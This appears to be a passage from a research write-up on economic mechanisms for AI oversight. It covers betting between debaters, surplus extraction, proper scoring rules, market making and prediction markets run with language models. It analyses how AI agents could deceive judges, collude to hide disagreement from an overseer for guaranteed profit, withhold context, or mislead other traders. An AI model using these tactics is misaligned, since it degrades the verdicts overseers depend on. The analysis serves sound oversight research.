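This is arbitrage, a profit that is guaranteed whatever the outcome. The middleman needs to know what the debaters believe, but nothing about the question or the judge. If two debaters acted on the average opening estimate in Prasad and Nguyen, 72.9%, a middleman could charge each 0.70 and again keep 0.40. Agents can also use arbitrage against an overseer who pays forecasters for accuracy.

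The debaters would do better to bet with each other. At a price of 0.55 for A's ticket, each would expect to gain 0.25 instead of 0.05. A middleman can therefore take most of the perceived surplus only if the debaters can't find each other or don't trust each other to pay. Competition would also reduce its share, because rival middlemen would undercut one another until the two prices added up to 1, for example 0.55 and 0.45. The debaters would then expect the same gains as from a direct bet.

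### An opponent who is closer to the truth

An agent with accurate beliefs can profit from A without finding anyone to take the other side. If A's true chance of winning is 0.5, whoever sells A a ticket for 0.75 gains 0.25 on average. The seller gains 0.75 if A loses but risks losing 0.25 if A wins. If A keeps buying over 100 independent debates with the same odds, the seller's total gain averages 25 with a standard deviation of 5, so it will almost certainly profit.

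When the debaters bet directly, who gains on average depends on the price as well as on who is better calibrated. At a price of 0.55, B sells A a ticket whose true expected value is 0.50 and gains 0.05 on average, although B expected to gain 0.25. At a price of 0.45, A gains 0.05 on average, even though A's belief is further from the truth than B's. If they split the perceived surplus equally, the price is halfway between their probabilities, and the debater whose probability is closer to the truth gains on average.

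### The overseer as bookmaker

An overseer could sell the tickets itself. With the same debaters and prices, it would keep 0.40 for each pair of tickets. If the debaters care only about expected payments and can stake any amount, they will buy as many tickets as it offers, so its profit has no upper limit. The usual problem of finding the most profitable mechanism therefore has no solution, because the overseer could improve on any mechanism by selling more tickets.

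Eliaz and Spiegler (2008), in *Optimal speculative trade among large traders*, identify the same obstacle in the study of speculation. They avoid it by studying traders large enough to move the price they bet on, so the cost of manipulation limits the stakes.

### Extraction when agents share a prior

A designer can also profit from bets when the agents have a common prior, but the profit comes from a different source and has a limit. In *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (1988), which builds on their 1985 work, Crémer and McLean studied a seller whose bidders have information about each other that the seller lacks. They characterised when the seller can earn as much on average as if it knew what every bidder was willing to pay. The method depends on finding suitable lotteries, which are in effect bets on what the other bidders will report.

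Suppose an overseer pays agents A and B to check the sources in two related documents. Each job is equally likely to be easy, costing the agent 1, or hard, costing it 3. The two jobs have the same difficulty with probability 0.8. Each agent knows only the difficulty of its own job, and this setup is common knowledge.

If the overseer pays a flat 3, both agents will accept, but an agent with an easy job keeps 2 more than its cost. Economists call this an informational rent, because the agent earns it only by knowing something the overseer doesn't. The overseer can instead pay A according to this table, and B according to the same table with the roles reversed:

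| | B reports easy | B reports hard |
|---|---|---|
| A reports easy | 1 | 1 |
| A reports hard | −1 | 4 |

Suppose B is honest. If A's job is hard, A thinks B's job is hard with probability 0.8, so reporting "hard" earns A 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 3 on average, which exactly covers its cost. If A's job is easy, A thinks B's job is easy with probability 0.8, so falsely reporting "hard" would earn it 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0 on average, while an honest report earns it 1, exactly its cost. Both agents are therefore honest in equilibrium, and neither keeps any rent. The overseer pays each agent 2 on average instead of 3.

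In this example, the overseer could even make honesty a dominant strategy by paying A 1/3 whenever B reports "easy" and 11/3 whenever B reports "hard". These payments also average 1 for an A with an easy job and 3 for an A with a hard one. A's report no longer affects its own pay, so A gains nothing by lying. But A still needs the right belief about B to expect the payments to cover its costs.

Neither agent expects to profit from these bets. The overseer gains only by no longer paying rents, so it can gain at most the rent the agents would otherwise have kept. A bookmaker who sells tickets to agents with different priors has no such limit, because each agent expects to gain from every ticket.

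### Which beliefs allow full extraction

Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018), in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, use the term "convex independence" for Crémer and McLean's requirement that no type of agent holds a belief that is a weighted average of other types' beliefs. The easy and hard types satisfy it because they hold different beliefs about B.

Suppose there is also a medium job, which costs 2.5, and the medium type thinks B is equally likely to report "easy" or "hard", a belief halfway between those of the other two types. A contract for the medium type must be worth at most 1 to the easy type and at most 3 to the hard type, or those types would falsely claim to be medium. Its value to the medium type is the average of those two values, so it is at most 2. That is less than the job costs, so the medium type would refuse it. The overseer must either leave some type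 with a rent or go without some type's work.

In the standard model, almost all beliefs satisfy convex independence if bets can depend on at least as many outcomes as there are types. Whether this makes full extraction normal is disputed. Full extraction fails if agents with different costs can hold the same belief about others, since no bet can then separate them. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, argue that the usual conclusion depends on considering only a family of priors that excludes some mixtures of its members. Lopomo and colleagues report that Heifetz and Neeman show the cases that allow full extraction to be rare in a measure-theoretic sense in a wider space of beliefs, but that later authors found them typical in a topological sense.

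Knowing the agents' beliefs matters more to an overseer. Suppose an agent with an easy job has a different prior and thinks B will report "easy" with probability only 0.5. With the values in the table above, it expects a false report of "hard" to bring it 1.5, which is 0.5 more than its cost, so it lies.

Lopomo and colleagues ask what the designer can do if it knows only a range for each type's beliefs. Suppose the easy type's probability that B reports "easy" could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, and the hard type's anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. If an agent reports "hard", the overseer can pay it 4.5 when the other agent also reports "hard" and charge it 0.5 otherwise. The expected payment is at least 3 for every hard type and at most 1 for every easy type, so honesty remains optimal throughout both ranges. A hard type with a belief of 0.3 keeps no rent, but one with a belief of 0.2 now keeps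 0.5. Lopomo and colleagues count this as full extraction because the rent falls to zero for at least one belief in the range.

The method fails if the ranges overlap. If an agent with either kind of job might hold a belief of 0.5, the contract for hard jobs would have to be worth both at least 3 and at most 1 under that belief, which is impossible. Lopomo and colleagues show that the designer can offer only a single contract when beliefs overlap enough. In this example, the overseer could go back to paying everyone 3. Extraction therefore remains possible under small doubts about the agents' beliefs but not under large ones.

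### Whether incentive constraints keep bets out

The 2004 draft of Ely and Chung's *Foundations of Dominant Strategy Mechanisms* supports a narrower claim than the one Eliaz and Spiegler attribute to that work. They credit it with showing that incentive constraints exclude bets from the auction that earns the most revenue, even when priors differ, which seems to suggest that a seller would not want to include bets at all.

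In one example, bidder 1 values an object at 4 or 9, and bidder 2 values it at 5 or 11. When bidder 1's value is low, the seller thinks bidder 2's value is high with probability 1/2, but bidder 1 thinks the probability is 2/5. Because they disagree, both can expect to profit from a bet. Suppose the seller pays bidder 1 $1 if bidder 2's value is low, and bidder 1 pays the seller $1.20 if it is high. When bidder 1's value is low, the seller expects to gain 10 cents from this bet, and bidder 1 expects to gain 12 cents.

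But the seller can't tell which value bidder 1 has. A bidder 1 with a high value thinks there is only a 1/4 chance that bidder 2's value is high, and the seller agrees. This bidder expects to gain 45 cents from the bet and accepts it too. Since bidder 1's value is low 60% of the time, the seller loses 12 cents on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 45 = −12). Ely and Chung show that any bet that suits both the seller and the low-value bidder also attracts the high-value bidder and makes the seller no profit overall.

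They chose these beliefs to make the best dominant-strategy auction optimal. They proved that such beliefs exist when the distribution of values meets a regularity condition, but not that incentive constraints rule out bets whenever priors differ.

Their second example shows the opposite. Bidder 1's value is 5 or 10, and bidder 2's is 2 or 4. The best dominant-strategy auction sells to bidder 1 for 10 if bidder 1's value is 10, and otherwise to bidder 2 for 2. According to the seller's estimate, bidder 1's value is always 5 when bidder 2's is 4. Suppose a bidder 2 with a value of 4 doesn't know this and gives at least a 1/12 chance to bidder 1's value being 10. The seller can offer to sell to bidder 2 for about 3.82 if bidder 1's value is 10, in exchange for bidder 2 paying about 2.02 instead of 2 if it is 5. Bidder 2 accepts, and the seller expects to collect the extra 0.02 or so without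 ever having to sell at 3.82. Using this bet and others, Ely and Chung prove that the seller can improve on the dominant-strategy auction in this example whatever the bidders believe.

According to *Undominated Mechanisms* (Börgers, Li and Wang, 2024), Tilman Börgers proved a more general result in 2017. He showed that when the seller doesn't know the bidders' beliefs, for any dominant-strategy mechanism there is another mechanism that does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. His argument uses side bets between agents without a common prior. The result is compatible with Ely and Chung's theorem about the revenue a seller can guarantee in the worst case, because a mechanism with side bets can match that guarantee and earn more under other beliefs.

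### What limits the profit

The simplest limit on a bookmaker's profit is the bettors' budgets. A debater with 10 units to spend can buy at most 13 tickets at 0.75. Budgets also limit extraction under a common prior, especially if the agents' information is only weakly related. In the job example, let r be the probability that both jobs have the same difficulty. To remove all rents, the payment for reporting "hard" must change by at least 2/(2r − 1) when the other agent's report changes. This minimum is about 3.3 at r = 0.8, 10 at r = 0.6, and 100 at r = 0.51. At r = 0.6, an agent who honestly reports "hard" must sometimes pay the overseer 3. If the overseer can't charge agents anything, an agent with an easy job keeps a rent of at least 1.

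Risk aversion has a similar effect. Suppose each debater has 100 units and maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth, a standard model of risk aversion. At the middleman's prices, A will spend 20 units on about 27 tickets, and B will spend about 14 units on about 22. The middleman earns at most 8.80, by selling 22 tickets to each. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) attributes to Jacques Robert the result that full extraction under a common prior fails if agents are risk-averse or have limited liability.

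Agents may also change the outcome of a bet. In the job example, A and B could both report "hard" every time. Each would then receive 4, and neither could gain by reporting "easy" instead, so this is also an equilibrium. If the agents can coordinate on it, the overseer loses 1 per agent instead of saving 1. Lopomo and colleagues list collusion among the known reasons that extraction fails.

The middleman in the debate is better protected because it has sold the same number of tickets on each side, so it pays out the same amount even if a debater loses on purpose. The manipulation instead harms the overseer, who gets a worse verdict. A seller who has sold tickets only to A lacks this protection, since A's chance of winning may rise above 0.5 once A has a stake in the result.

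An agent may also refuse a bet because it suspects that the seller knows more. Suppose A thinks that, with probability k, the seller knows who will win and will sell A a ticket only if A is going to lose, and that otherwise the seller knows nothing and always sells. When A receives an offer, its estimate of its chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.8(1 − k) / (0.8(1 − k) + 0.2). At a price of 0.75, A refuses if k is above 0.25. A middleman can ease this suspicion by showing A that it has sold B the same number of tickets, so the middleman has no stake in the verdict.

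Finally, the seller may not know what the debaters believe. Suppose A's and B's probabilities that A will win are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A seller who knew both probabilities could earn an average of 1/6 from each pair of tickets on the debaters' own victories. If the seller must instead post one price for both tickets, and sells only when both debaters buy, the best price is 2/3 and the average profit is 1/27. This is less than a quarter of what the seller could earn per pair by knowing the debaters' beliefs. Private priors still don't cap total profit, because the seller could offer larger tickets.

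Private priors can also prevent agents from making the best bets among themselves. Eliaz and Spiegler describe a scheme in which two parties each guess an outcome and, if only one is right, the other pays them. Two parties who assign the same outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 would both guess that outcome, and so miss a bet that both wanted.

Eliaz and Spiegler's 2008 article extends the problem to a market with several large buyers and sellers, who bet on a future price and each know only their own prior. If there are as many buyers as sellers, an auction like the one in their two-party model can achieve the largest possible perceived gain for any distribution of priors. The traders bid for a ticket that pays out if trade happens below the maximum price. If one seller faces several buyers, no mechanism can achieve this gain. If there are more sellers than buyers, some distributions of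 priors allow it, and adding sellers makes it easier because the traders' manipulation costs become closer to equal. Eliaz and Spiegler call the market model highly stylised, and it concerns the traders' joint gain rather than a bookmaker's profit. It gives no general reason to expect that private priors will prevent betting in large groups.

### What extraction does to oversight

If agents can spend their winnings on computing time or later tasks, betting gives more resources to those who predict the judge well, whether or not they are honest. In the earlier example with two kinds of judge, A thinks 90% of judges are careful and argues honestly, while B thinks 20% are and argues deceptively. A puts its chance of winning at 0.84, and B puts A's chance at 0.42. Suppose B sells A a ticket that pays 1 if A wins, at a price of 0.63, halfway between the two estimates. If 90% of judges are careful,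 the honest debater gains an average of 0.21 per ticket. If 20% are, the deceptive debater wins most of the debates and also gains an average of 0.21 per ticket from its honest opponent.

Over time, these losses could make the verdicts less informative. Suppose A starts with 10 units of computing time and spends 0.75 units on a ticket in each debate, though its true chance of winning is 0.5. On average, it will run out after about 40 debates. It may then be unable to check its opponent's sources, and false claims it would once have exposed may go unanswered. If a middleman collects the losses instead, both debaters could run short while an agent that contributed nothing to the debate accumulates resources.

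An overseer that acts as bookmaker keeps the resources out of other agents' hands but may acquire a stake in the verdict. If it sells ten tickets on A and one on B, it pays out 10 when A wins and 1 when B wins. Debaters who know this have reason to doubt that the overseer will choose and instruct the judge fairly. Selling equal numbers of tickets on both sides removes this conflict of interest, though large tickets still give debaters more reason to win by whatever means they think will work.

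Even with equal sales, the overseer profits only while the debaters disagree. If one debater deceives only because it underestimates the share of careful judges, publishing records of the judges' past decisions could make it honest, but would also reduce the overseer's income. An overseer that depends on this income has a reason to withhold the records.

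## Truthful trading in markets that predict a judge

An overseer that sells bets makes a profit when agents disagree. To learn what a judge will decide, it can instead pay agents for accurate forecasts, either one at a time or in a market where they trade against each other.

### Why a forecaster would report its true belief

Suppose an overseer asks an agent how likely a judge is to accept a claim, and the agent believes the probability is 0.8. The overseer might pay the reported probability r if the judge accepts the claim and 1 − r if not. The agent would expect a payment of 0.8r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.2 + 0.6r, so it would do best by reporting 1.

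Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster expects most from reporting its true probability. The quadratic score is one such rule. It pays 1 minus the squared distance between the report and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the judge accepts and 0 if not. An agent that believes p and reports r expects:

1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when r = p. The agent with a belief of 0.8 would lose 0.04 on average by reporting 1. The formula doesn't depend on other agents, so forecasters with different priors will all report truthfully. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (Chun and Shachter, 2012) defines a mechanism as strictly proper if the truth is a player's single best report whatever the others report.

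The argument has four premises:

- The report does not affect the outcome.
- The forecaster is risk-neutral, so it cares only about its average payment.
- The forecaster acts once, so it cannot mislead others now and profit later.
- The forecaster has no outside stake, such as a payment from someone else that depends on its report.

The first premise fails if the judge defers to the forecast. Suppose the judge accepts the claim with probability 0.1 + 0.8r after seeing a forecast of r. A forecast of 0.5 is then accurate and earns the forecaster 0.75 on average. But a forecast of 1 makes the judge accept with probability 0.9, and a forecast of 0 makes the judge reject with probability 0.9, so either one earns 0.9 on average. The forecaster therefore does best by pushing the judge toward one extreme. The overseer can prevent this by hiding the forecast from the judge.

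The rule also needs an outcome to compare with the report, and here the judge's decision provides one. Peer prediction instead compares agents' reports with each other.

### Paying each trader for improving the price

Robin Hanson's 2003 market scoring rule applies one scoring rule to traders who take turns. Each trader replaces the current probability, or price, with its own. Once the outcome is known, the trader receives the score of its report minus the score of the report before it. A trader cannot change the earlier report, so if it acts only once, it still expects to do best by reporting honestly. With the quadratic score, a trader who believes p and finds a price of y expects to gain (y − p)² by moving the price to p.

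Most of these payments cancel out, so in total the overseer pays the score of the final price minus the score of the opening price. If the market opens at 0.5, this total is at most 0.25, however many traders take part.

*Designing Informative Securities* (2012) explains that such a market is equivalent to one where an automated market maker always offers to buy and sell tickets at posted prices. With the quadratic score, moving the price from y up to r is the same as buying 2(r − y) tickets that each pay 1 if the judge accepts, at an average price of (y + r)/2.

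This equivalence shows what happens when traders have different priors. Suppose agent A believes the judge will accept with probability 0.8, agent B believes 0.3, and neither treats the other's opinion as evidence. A buys one ticket at 0.55 each time it raises the price from 0.3 to 0.8, and B sells one at 0.55 each time it lowers the price back to 0.3. Each expects to gain 0.25 per trade, so they will keep trading for as long as the overseer lets them. The overseer's payments cancel over each full cycle, so the agents are in effect betting against each other through the overseer's market, and a ban on side wagers would not stop them. The final price will be either 0.3 or 0.8, depending on who traded last.

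A trader who trades more than once may also gain by misleading others. Suppose A believes 0.8, the market opens at 0.5, and B trusts A's report so much that it moves the price halfway from that report to 0 or 1, whichever is closer. If A honestly reports 0.8, B moves the price to 0.9 and A moves it back, for an expected total gain of 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. If A first reports 0.2, it expects to lose 0.27 on that trade. But B then moves the price to 0.1, and A expects to gain 0.49 by raising it to 0.8, for a total of 0.22.

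### How market making works

*AI safety via market making* replaces the outcome of an ordinary prediction market with a human's final opinion. A predictor forecasts that opinion, while an adversary writes arguments to shift the forecast. For a yes-or-no question, the forecast is the probability that the human will answer yes. The adversary can query the predictor before writing each argument. Once the predictions stabilize, the human gives a final probability based on all the arguments.

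Training rewards the predictor for how close each prediction is to the human's final probability, and the adversary for how far the next prediction moves.

For example, suppose the question is whether a drug works, and the predictor starts at 0.3. The adversary cites a favourable trial, and the prediction rises to 0.7. The adversary then points out that the journal has retracted the trial, and the prediction falls to 0.2, where the human also ends up. The adversary earns 0.4 for the first move and 0.5 for the second. After training on many such questions, the predictor should learn to start near 0.2 and to stay there when it sees the trial, because it expects the retraction. The adversary then gains nothing by citing the trial.

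Hubinger arrived at this design by imagining a trader who can influence the event they bet on. Such a trader profits most by moving the event's probability as far as possible from the market price. If the price is stable despite this power, it must already reflect everything traders could do. In market making, arguments take the place of the trader's influence, so a stable prediction estimates what the human would think after hearing every argument that might change their mind.

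Hubinger requires both models to be myopic, meaning that they optimize only their reward for the current step. This serves the same purpose as the premise that a trader acts once. A far-sighted adversary might release its information in small pieces to collect more reward over time, while a myopic one should immediately present everything that pushes the prediction in one direction. Hubinger also warns that a predictor is not automatically myopic, because its prediction can influence the opinion it predicts.

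He proposes using the predictor to help people check both models for myopia. He expects this to be easier than checking debaters, who may plan within a debate but not across debates. In market making, the overseer only has to detect whether a model plans over several steps, not how far ahead it plans.

The predictions may never settle if, for every answer, the adversary can find an argument that moves the human away from it. A commenter on the post raised another limitation. In market making, the human has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments shown, while a debate judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better.

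### When the predictor and the adversary disagree about the judge

Suppose the human gives a false claim a probability of 0.8, and the adversary could point out that one of the claim's citations is wrong. A careful human would then move to 0.2, but a credulous one would stay at 0.8. This human is careful, but the predictor thinks there is a 90% chance that the human is credulous. If the adversary made the argument, the predictor would lower its prediction only to 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74.

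The adversary can learn this by querying the predictor. The adversary's reward depends on the next prediction, so it expects only 0.06 from the argument even if it is certain that the human is careful. If the procedure stops when no argument would move the prediction by at least 0.1, the human never hears about the citation and stays at 0.8. The predictor's forecast of 0.8 then appears correct, so training does not correct its prior.

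The overseer could instead reward the adversary for how far the human actually moves. An adversary that thinks the human is careful with probability 0.9 would then expect a reward of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 from the argument, and would make it. The human's reaction would reveal the predictor's mistake. The disagreement helps the overseer here, because an adversary that shared the predictor's prior would expect only 0.06 and might choose another argument.

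But it also gives the models something to bet on. The predictor thinks the adversary's reward will average 0.06, while the adversary expects 0.54. If the adversary pays the predictor 0.30 for a promise to match that reward, each expects to gain 0.24. The adversary then earns twice as much for every change in the human's opinion, whether its arguments are sound or misleading.

### Paying for information that survives later scrutiny

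*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) generalises market making from yes-or-no forecasts to any decision a human has to make. Copies of a model take turns giving the human information. After each contribution, the human records the decision they would make. At the end, they use everything they have learned to estimate how much each contribution improved the decision, and pay each copy that amount minus the cost of its information. This works like a market scoring rule, except that the human's final judgement replaces the outcome.

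An example from the paper shows why the payment has to wait until the end. A human gives an event a probability of 0.1. A persuasive but incomplete report raises this to 0.4, while the report with the missing context raises it only to 0.2. If the human uses a quadratic score and pays for the immediate improvement as it appears to them, a copy earns (0.4 − 0.1)² = 0.09 for the report alone and (0.2 − 0.1)² = 0.01 for the report with its context, so it does better by leaving out the context. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh use a logarithmic score, which gives the same result.

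If the human pays at the end, a later copy can supply the missing context, which brings the human's final probability to 0.2. Measured against that probability, the report alone increased the human's error from 0.1 to 0.2, so the first copy loses 0.03. The later copy earns 0.04. The first copy would have earned 0.01 if it had provided the context itself.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that, in an equilibrium where every copy responds optimally to what came before, the first copy gives information that no later copy can profitably add to, so the others say nothing. Of all such information, the first copy chooses whatever seems most valuable to the human at the time.

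The model assumes a common prior, and the result can fail without one. Suppose supplying the context costs a copy 0.005, and the second copy thinks the human is only 10% likely to consider it. The second copy expects to earn 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004, less than the cost, so it stays silent. If the first copy knows this, it gives the report without the context and earns 0.09. The human ends at 0.4 instead of 0.2, even if the first copy's beliefs about the human are accurate.

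The copies might also collude, because their rewards do not add up to a constant. Together they earn 0.09 if nobody mentions the context and only about 0.01 if someone does. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh rely on another copy always being able to join and expose them. A newcomer could earn up to 0.04 by supplying the context, so the extra 0.08 from collusion could compensate at most two newcomers for staying silent.

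Even with a common prior, the mechanism does not always bring out the best information. Suppose a correct argument has a misleading rebuttal that costs little to make but would cost 100 to answer. No copy will make the correct argument, because another copy would rebut it and nobody would spend the 100 to defend it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the resulting loss cannot exceed the cost of defending the right answer, but have not yet done so.

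### What the price means

With a common prior, a market price can combine information scattered among the traders. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) restates Michael Ostrovsky's 2012 theorem about a market scoring rule with unlimited rounds of trading and traders whose pooled information reveals the answer. If the security is separable, its price converges to its true value in every Nash equilibrium. This holds for any opening price and any strictly proper scoring rule, even if the traders plan ahead and have reasons to mislead one another at first.

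A security is not separable if, under some common prior, every trader's expected value is the same number whatever the trader has learned, even though the security's actual value still varies. The market can then get stuck at an uninformative price. For example, suppose two traders each read a different study, and a judge accepts a claim if the studies agree and rejects it otherwise. Each study is independently equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. Whatever a trader reads, it thinks the judge will accept with probability 0.5. A market that opens at 0.5 therefore stays there, although the traders together know the answer.

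The market reaches the correct price if the judge will accept only when both studies are favourable. A trader who reads an unfavourable study moves the price to 0, and one who reads a favourable study moves it to 0.5. The other trader can infer the study's result from the price and then move the price to the correct value.

Separability guarantees that the market will eventually combine the traders' information, but not that they will trade honestly along the way. According to *Informational Substitutes* (2017), traders' strategies depend crucially on how their private signals relate to each other.

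If traders have different priors, separability is no longer enough. A and B, who moved the price back and forth between 0.8 and 0.3, had no private information to combine. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* gives a condition under which myopic traders with different priors still reach the true value. Even after the traders have stopped learning from one another, some trader must be able to tell, in at least one situation the traders still consider possible, that the value is above or below some threshold. In a market on a judge, a trader who might have seen the judge's draft decision could meet this condition, but a trader who only has an opinion about how such judges usually behave would not.

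In other markets, a price can reflect traders' wealth as much as their beliefs. Chun and Shachter cite a 2006 model by Charles Manski in which the price of a ticket that pays 1 if an event occurs is a quantile of traders' beliefs, weighted by their budgets. To see why, suppose every trader is risk-neutral and spends its whole budget on whichever side it thinks is underpriced. At a price of π, traders who believe the event is more likely than π buy tickets on it at π each, and the others buy tickets against it at 1 − π each. The two groups must buy the same number of tickets, so the first group must hold a fraction π of the total budget.

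A price of 0.6 therefore means traders with 60% of the money believe the probability is above 0.6, and traders with 40% believe it is below. If the first group's beliefs are all just above 0.6 and the second group's are all 0, the budget-weighted average belief is about 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.36. If the first group is certain of the event and the second group's beliefs are all just below 0.6, the average is about 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. So a price of 0.6 is compatible with an average belief anywhere between 0.36 and 0.84.

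If A believes 0.8, B believes 0.3 and they have equal budgets, the price in this model is 0.5. If A has three times as much money as B, the price is 0.75, although neither belief has changed. Chun and Shachter note that if traders instead maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, the price equals the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs. The price would then be 0.55 with equal wealth and 0.675 if A had three times as much as B.

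So in the first model, if A had merely been lucky in earlier bets, an overseer would be wrong to read 0.75 as the probability that the judge will accept.

### Outside stakes and hedging

Suppose an agent receives k from someone else for each unit of probability it reports, in addition to its quadratic score. If it believes the probability is p, it chooses the report r that maximises kr − (r − p)², which is r = p + k/2, provided this is at most 1. With k = 0.2, an agent that believes 0.6 reports 0.7. It loses 0.01 in expected score but receives an extra 0.02 from the outside payment.

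The stake could come from a side wager on the price or from training that gave the agent a preference for one answer. An overseer who knows k can subtract the distortion. The overseer can also reduce it by raising the reward for accuracy. For example, multiplying the score by 10 cuts the distortion from 0.10 to 0.01. In a market scoring rule, the next trader can profit by correcting the price, but only if it recognises the distortion. A trader that takes the higher price as evidence about the judge may leave the price unchanged.

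Suppose an agent wins a prize if the judge accepts the claim, and its report cannot influence the judge. If the agent is risk-neutral, the prize does not change its best report. But a risk-averse agent may report a lower probability of acceptance to insure itself against missing the prize. Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler analysed this problem in 1988.

For example, suppose a debater also forecasts the verdict. It receives 1 for winning plus its quadratic score, has no other wealth, and maximises the expected logarithm of the total. If it thinks its chance of winning is 0.5, its best report is about 0.36. The lower report gives it a higher score if it loses, when it needs the money most. An overseer who assumed the report was truthful would conclude that the debater expects to lose.

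Risk aversion distorts reports even without the prize. If a risk-averse agent's only wealth is its quadratic score and it believes the probability is 0.8, it does best by reporting about 0.70, because a report closer to 0.5 makes its payment less variable. The distortion shrinks if the payment is small compared with the agent's other wealth. The distortions from the prize and from risk aversion also occur when all the agents have a common prior.

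### A certain profit from hiding disagreement

Different priors cause another failure when forecasters can share their payments. Suppose the overseer pays A and B separately by the quadratic score. A believes 0.8 and B believes 0.3, but they agree to both report 0.55. Their total payments are:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reports, 0.8 and 0.3 | 1.470 | 1.270 |
| Both report 0.55 | 1.595 | 1.395 |
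| Joint gain | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Together, the forecasters gain 0.125 whatever the judge decides, which is arbitrage at the overseer's expense. When agents bet only with each other, their actual gains add up to zero, but here the overseer pays them more for reports that contain less information.

A and B need a side payment for the agreement to benefit both. Without one, each would expect to lose 0.0625 by reporting 0.55 instead of its own belief. If B pays A 0.225 when the judge accepts and A pays B 0.275 when the judge rejects, each gets 0.0625 more than it would have earned by reporting honestly, whatever the judge decides. These payments are equivalent to A buying half a ticket from B at a price of 0.55 per ticket.

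Chun and Shachter prove that every strictly proper scoring rule for an event with two possible outcomes allows such arbitrage whenever the forecasters disagree. They credit Simon French with suggesting a similar result in 1985 for a class that includes the quadratic score. Under the quadratic score, the joint gain is proportional to the square of the difference between the forecasters' probabilities. Two forecasters who believe 0.2 and 0.8 gain nine times as much by both reporting 0.5 as two who believe 0.4 and 0.6.

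*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) shows that, for a broad class of scoring rules, forecasters get the largest guaranteed gain by all reporting the same average of their beliefs. The type of average depends on the rule. For the quadratic score, it is the ordinary average.

The forecasters can collude without knowing it. Chun and Shachter describe an intermediary, such as a web portal, that collects honest forecasts, submits the shared report in their place, and pays each forecaster what its honest report would have earned. The intermediary keeps 0.125 in the example and takes no risk.

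Making the forecasters compete does not solve the problem. Under one common rule, each player receives its own score minus the group's average score, so the payments add up to zero. If A and B compete with a third forecaster under this rule, they can still gain about 0.042 together by both reporting 0.55 instead of their beliefs, this time at the third forecaster's expense. With the same reports, they gain 0.125 together in Hanson's market if another trader acts between them and does not change its report in response.

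When both forecasters report 0.55 instead of 0.8 and 0.3, the overseer can't tell that they disagreed. If one expects a careful judge and the other a credulous one, their disagreement may be a reason to examine the judge. The shared report is not necessarily a bad forecast, since an overseer who received 0.8 and 0.3 might have averaged them anyway.

*Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (2021) shows that truthful payment rules can prevent guaranteed gains from collusion. *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) shows that they can also prevent collusion that raises forecasters' expected rewards.

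### Market making with language models

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of market making in which the same language model played both the market maker and the trader. The market maker gave a judgement, its reasoning and a probability. The trader then wrote an argument to shift that probability as far as possible. This repeated until the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other or the market maker had given ten judgements.

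The experiment used models from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families on five sets of questions with known answers. Gho and colleagues compared the accuracy of the market maker's final judgement with that of its first. The average changes, in percentage points, were:

| | GPT | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Scruples (everyday dilemmas) | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
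| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| ETHICS, common sense | +1.8 | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| ETHICS, justice | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

Results varied widely between models. Llama 70B gained 17 points on TruthfulQA, while the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B lost about 3 points on the common-sense part of ETHICS. Medium-sized models tended to gain most. Gho and colleagues suggest these models can use the arguments but are still unsure enough to change their answers, whereas larger models have less room to improve. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate.

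These results provide little evidence about whether market making rewards honesty. Gho and colleagues prompted the models instead of training them on the rewards in Hubinger's proposal, and there was no human whose final opinion the market maker had to predict. Some of the improvement may have come from giving a model more chances to reconsider its answer. Gho and colleagues also used the same model in both roles, which left little room for different priors. They list this as a limitation and note that they did not test traders that set out to deceive.

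### Trading on private information

Galanis ran 4,076 prediction markets to test whether language models could infer one another's information from prices. In each market, three models with £1,000 each took turns trading on whether a company's profits would exceed a target, under a logarithmic market scoring rule. The answer depended on three signals, each equally likely to be Yes or No. The traders had a common prior and knew how the signals determined the answer. Together, they always had enough information to work out the answer.

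There were four levels of difficulty, and at the first three, each trader saw one signal. In the hard version, the answer was Yes only if all three signals were Yes, and all three were. The first trader, who sees a Yes signal, should move the price to 0.25. The second can infer from this price that the first signal is Yes, so the second should move the price to 0.5, and the third should move it to 1.

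In the very hard version, each trader saw two of the three signals, and the answer was Yes only if exactly two signals were Yes. All three were Yes, so the right answer was No. The first trader saw two Yes signals and should have set the price at 0.5. If it had seen two No signals, it would have known the answer was No and set the price at 0, so a price of 0.5 rules out two No signals. The second trader should also have chosen 0.5, which would rule out more possibilities. From these two prices, the third trader could work out the signal it had not seen and move the price to 0.

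The securities were separable at every difficulty level, so Ostrovsky's theorem predicts that fully rational traders would always reach the right price, given enough rounds. In the first wave of 1,772 markets, run in January 2026 with eight models, the median price of the right answer was almost 1 in the two easier versions, but only 0.73 in the hard version and 0.5 in the very hard one.

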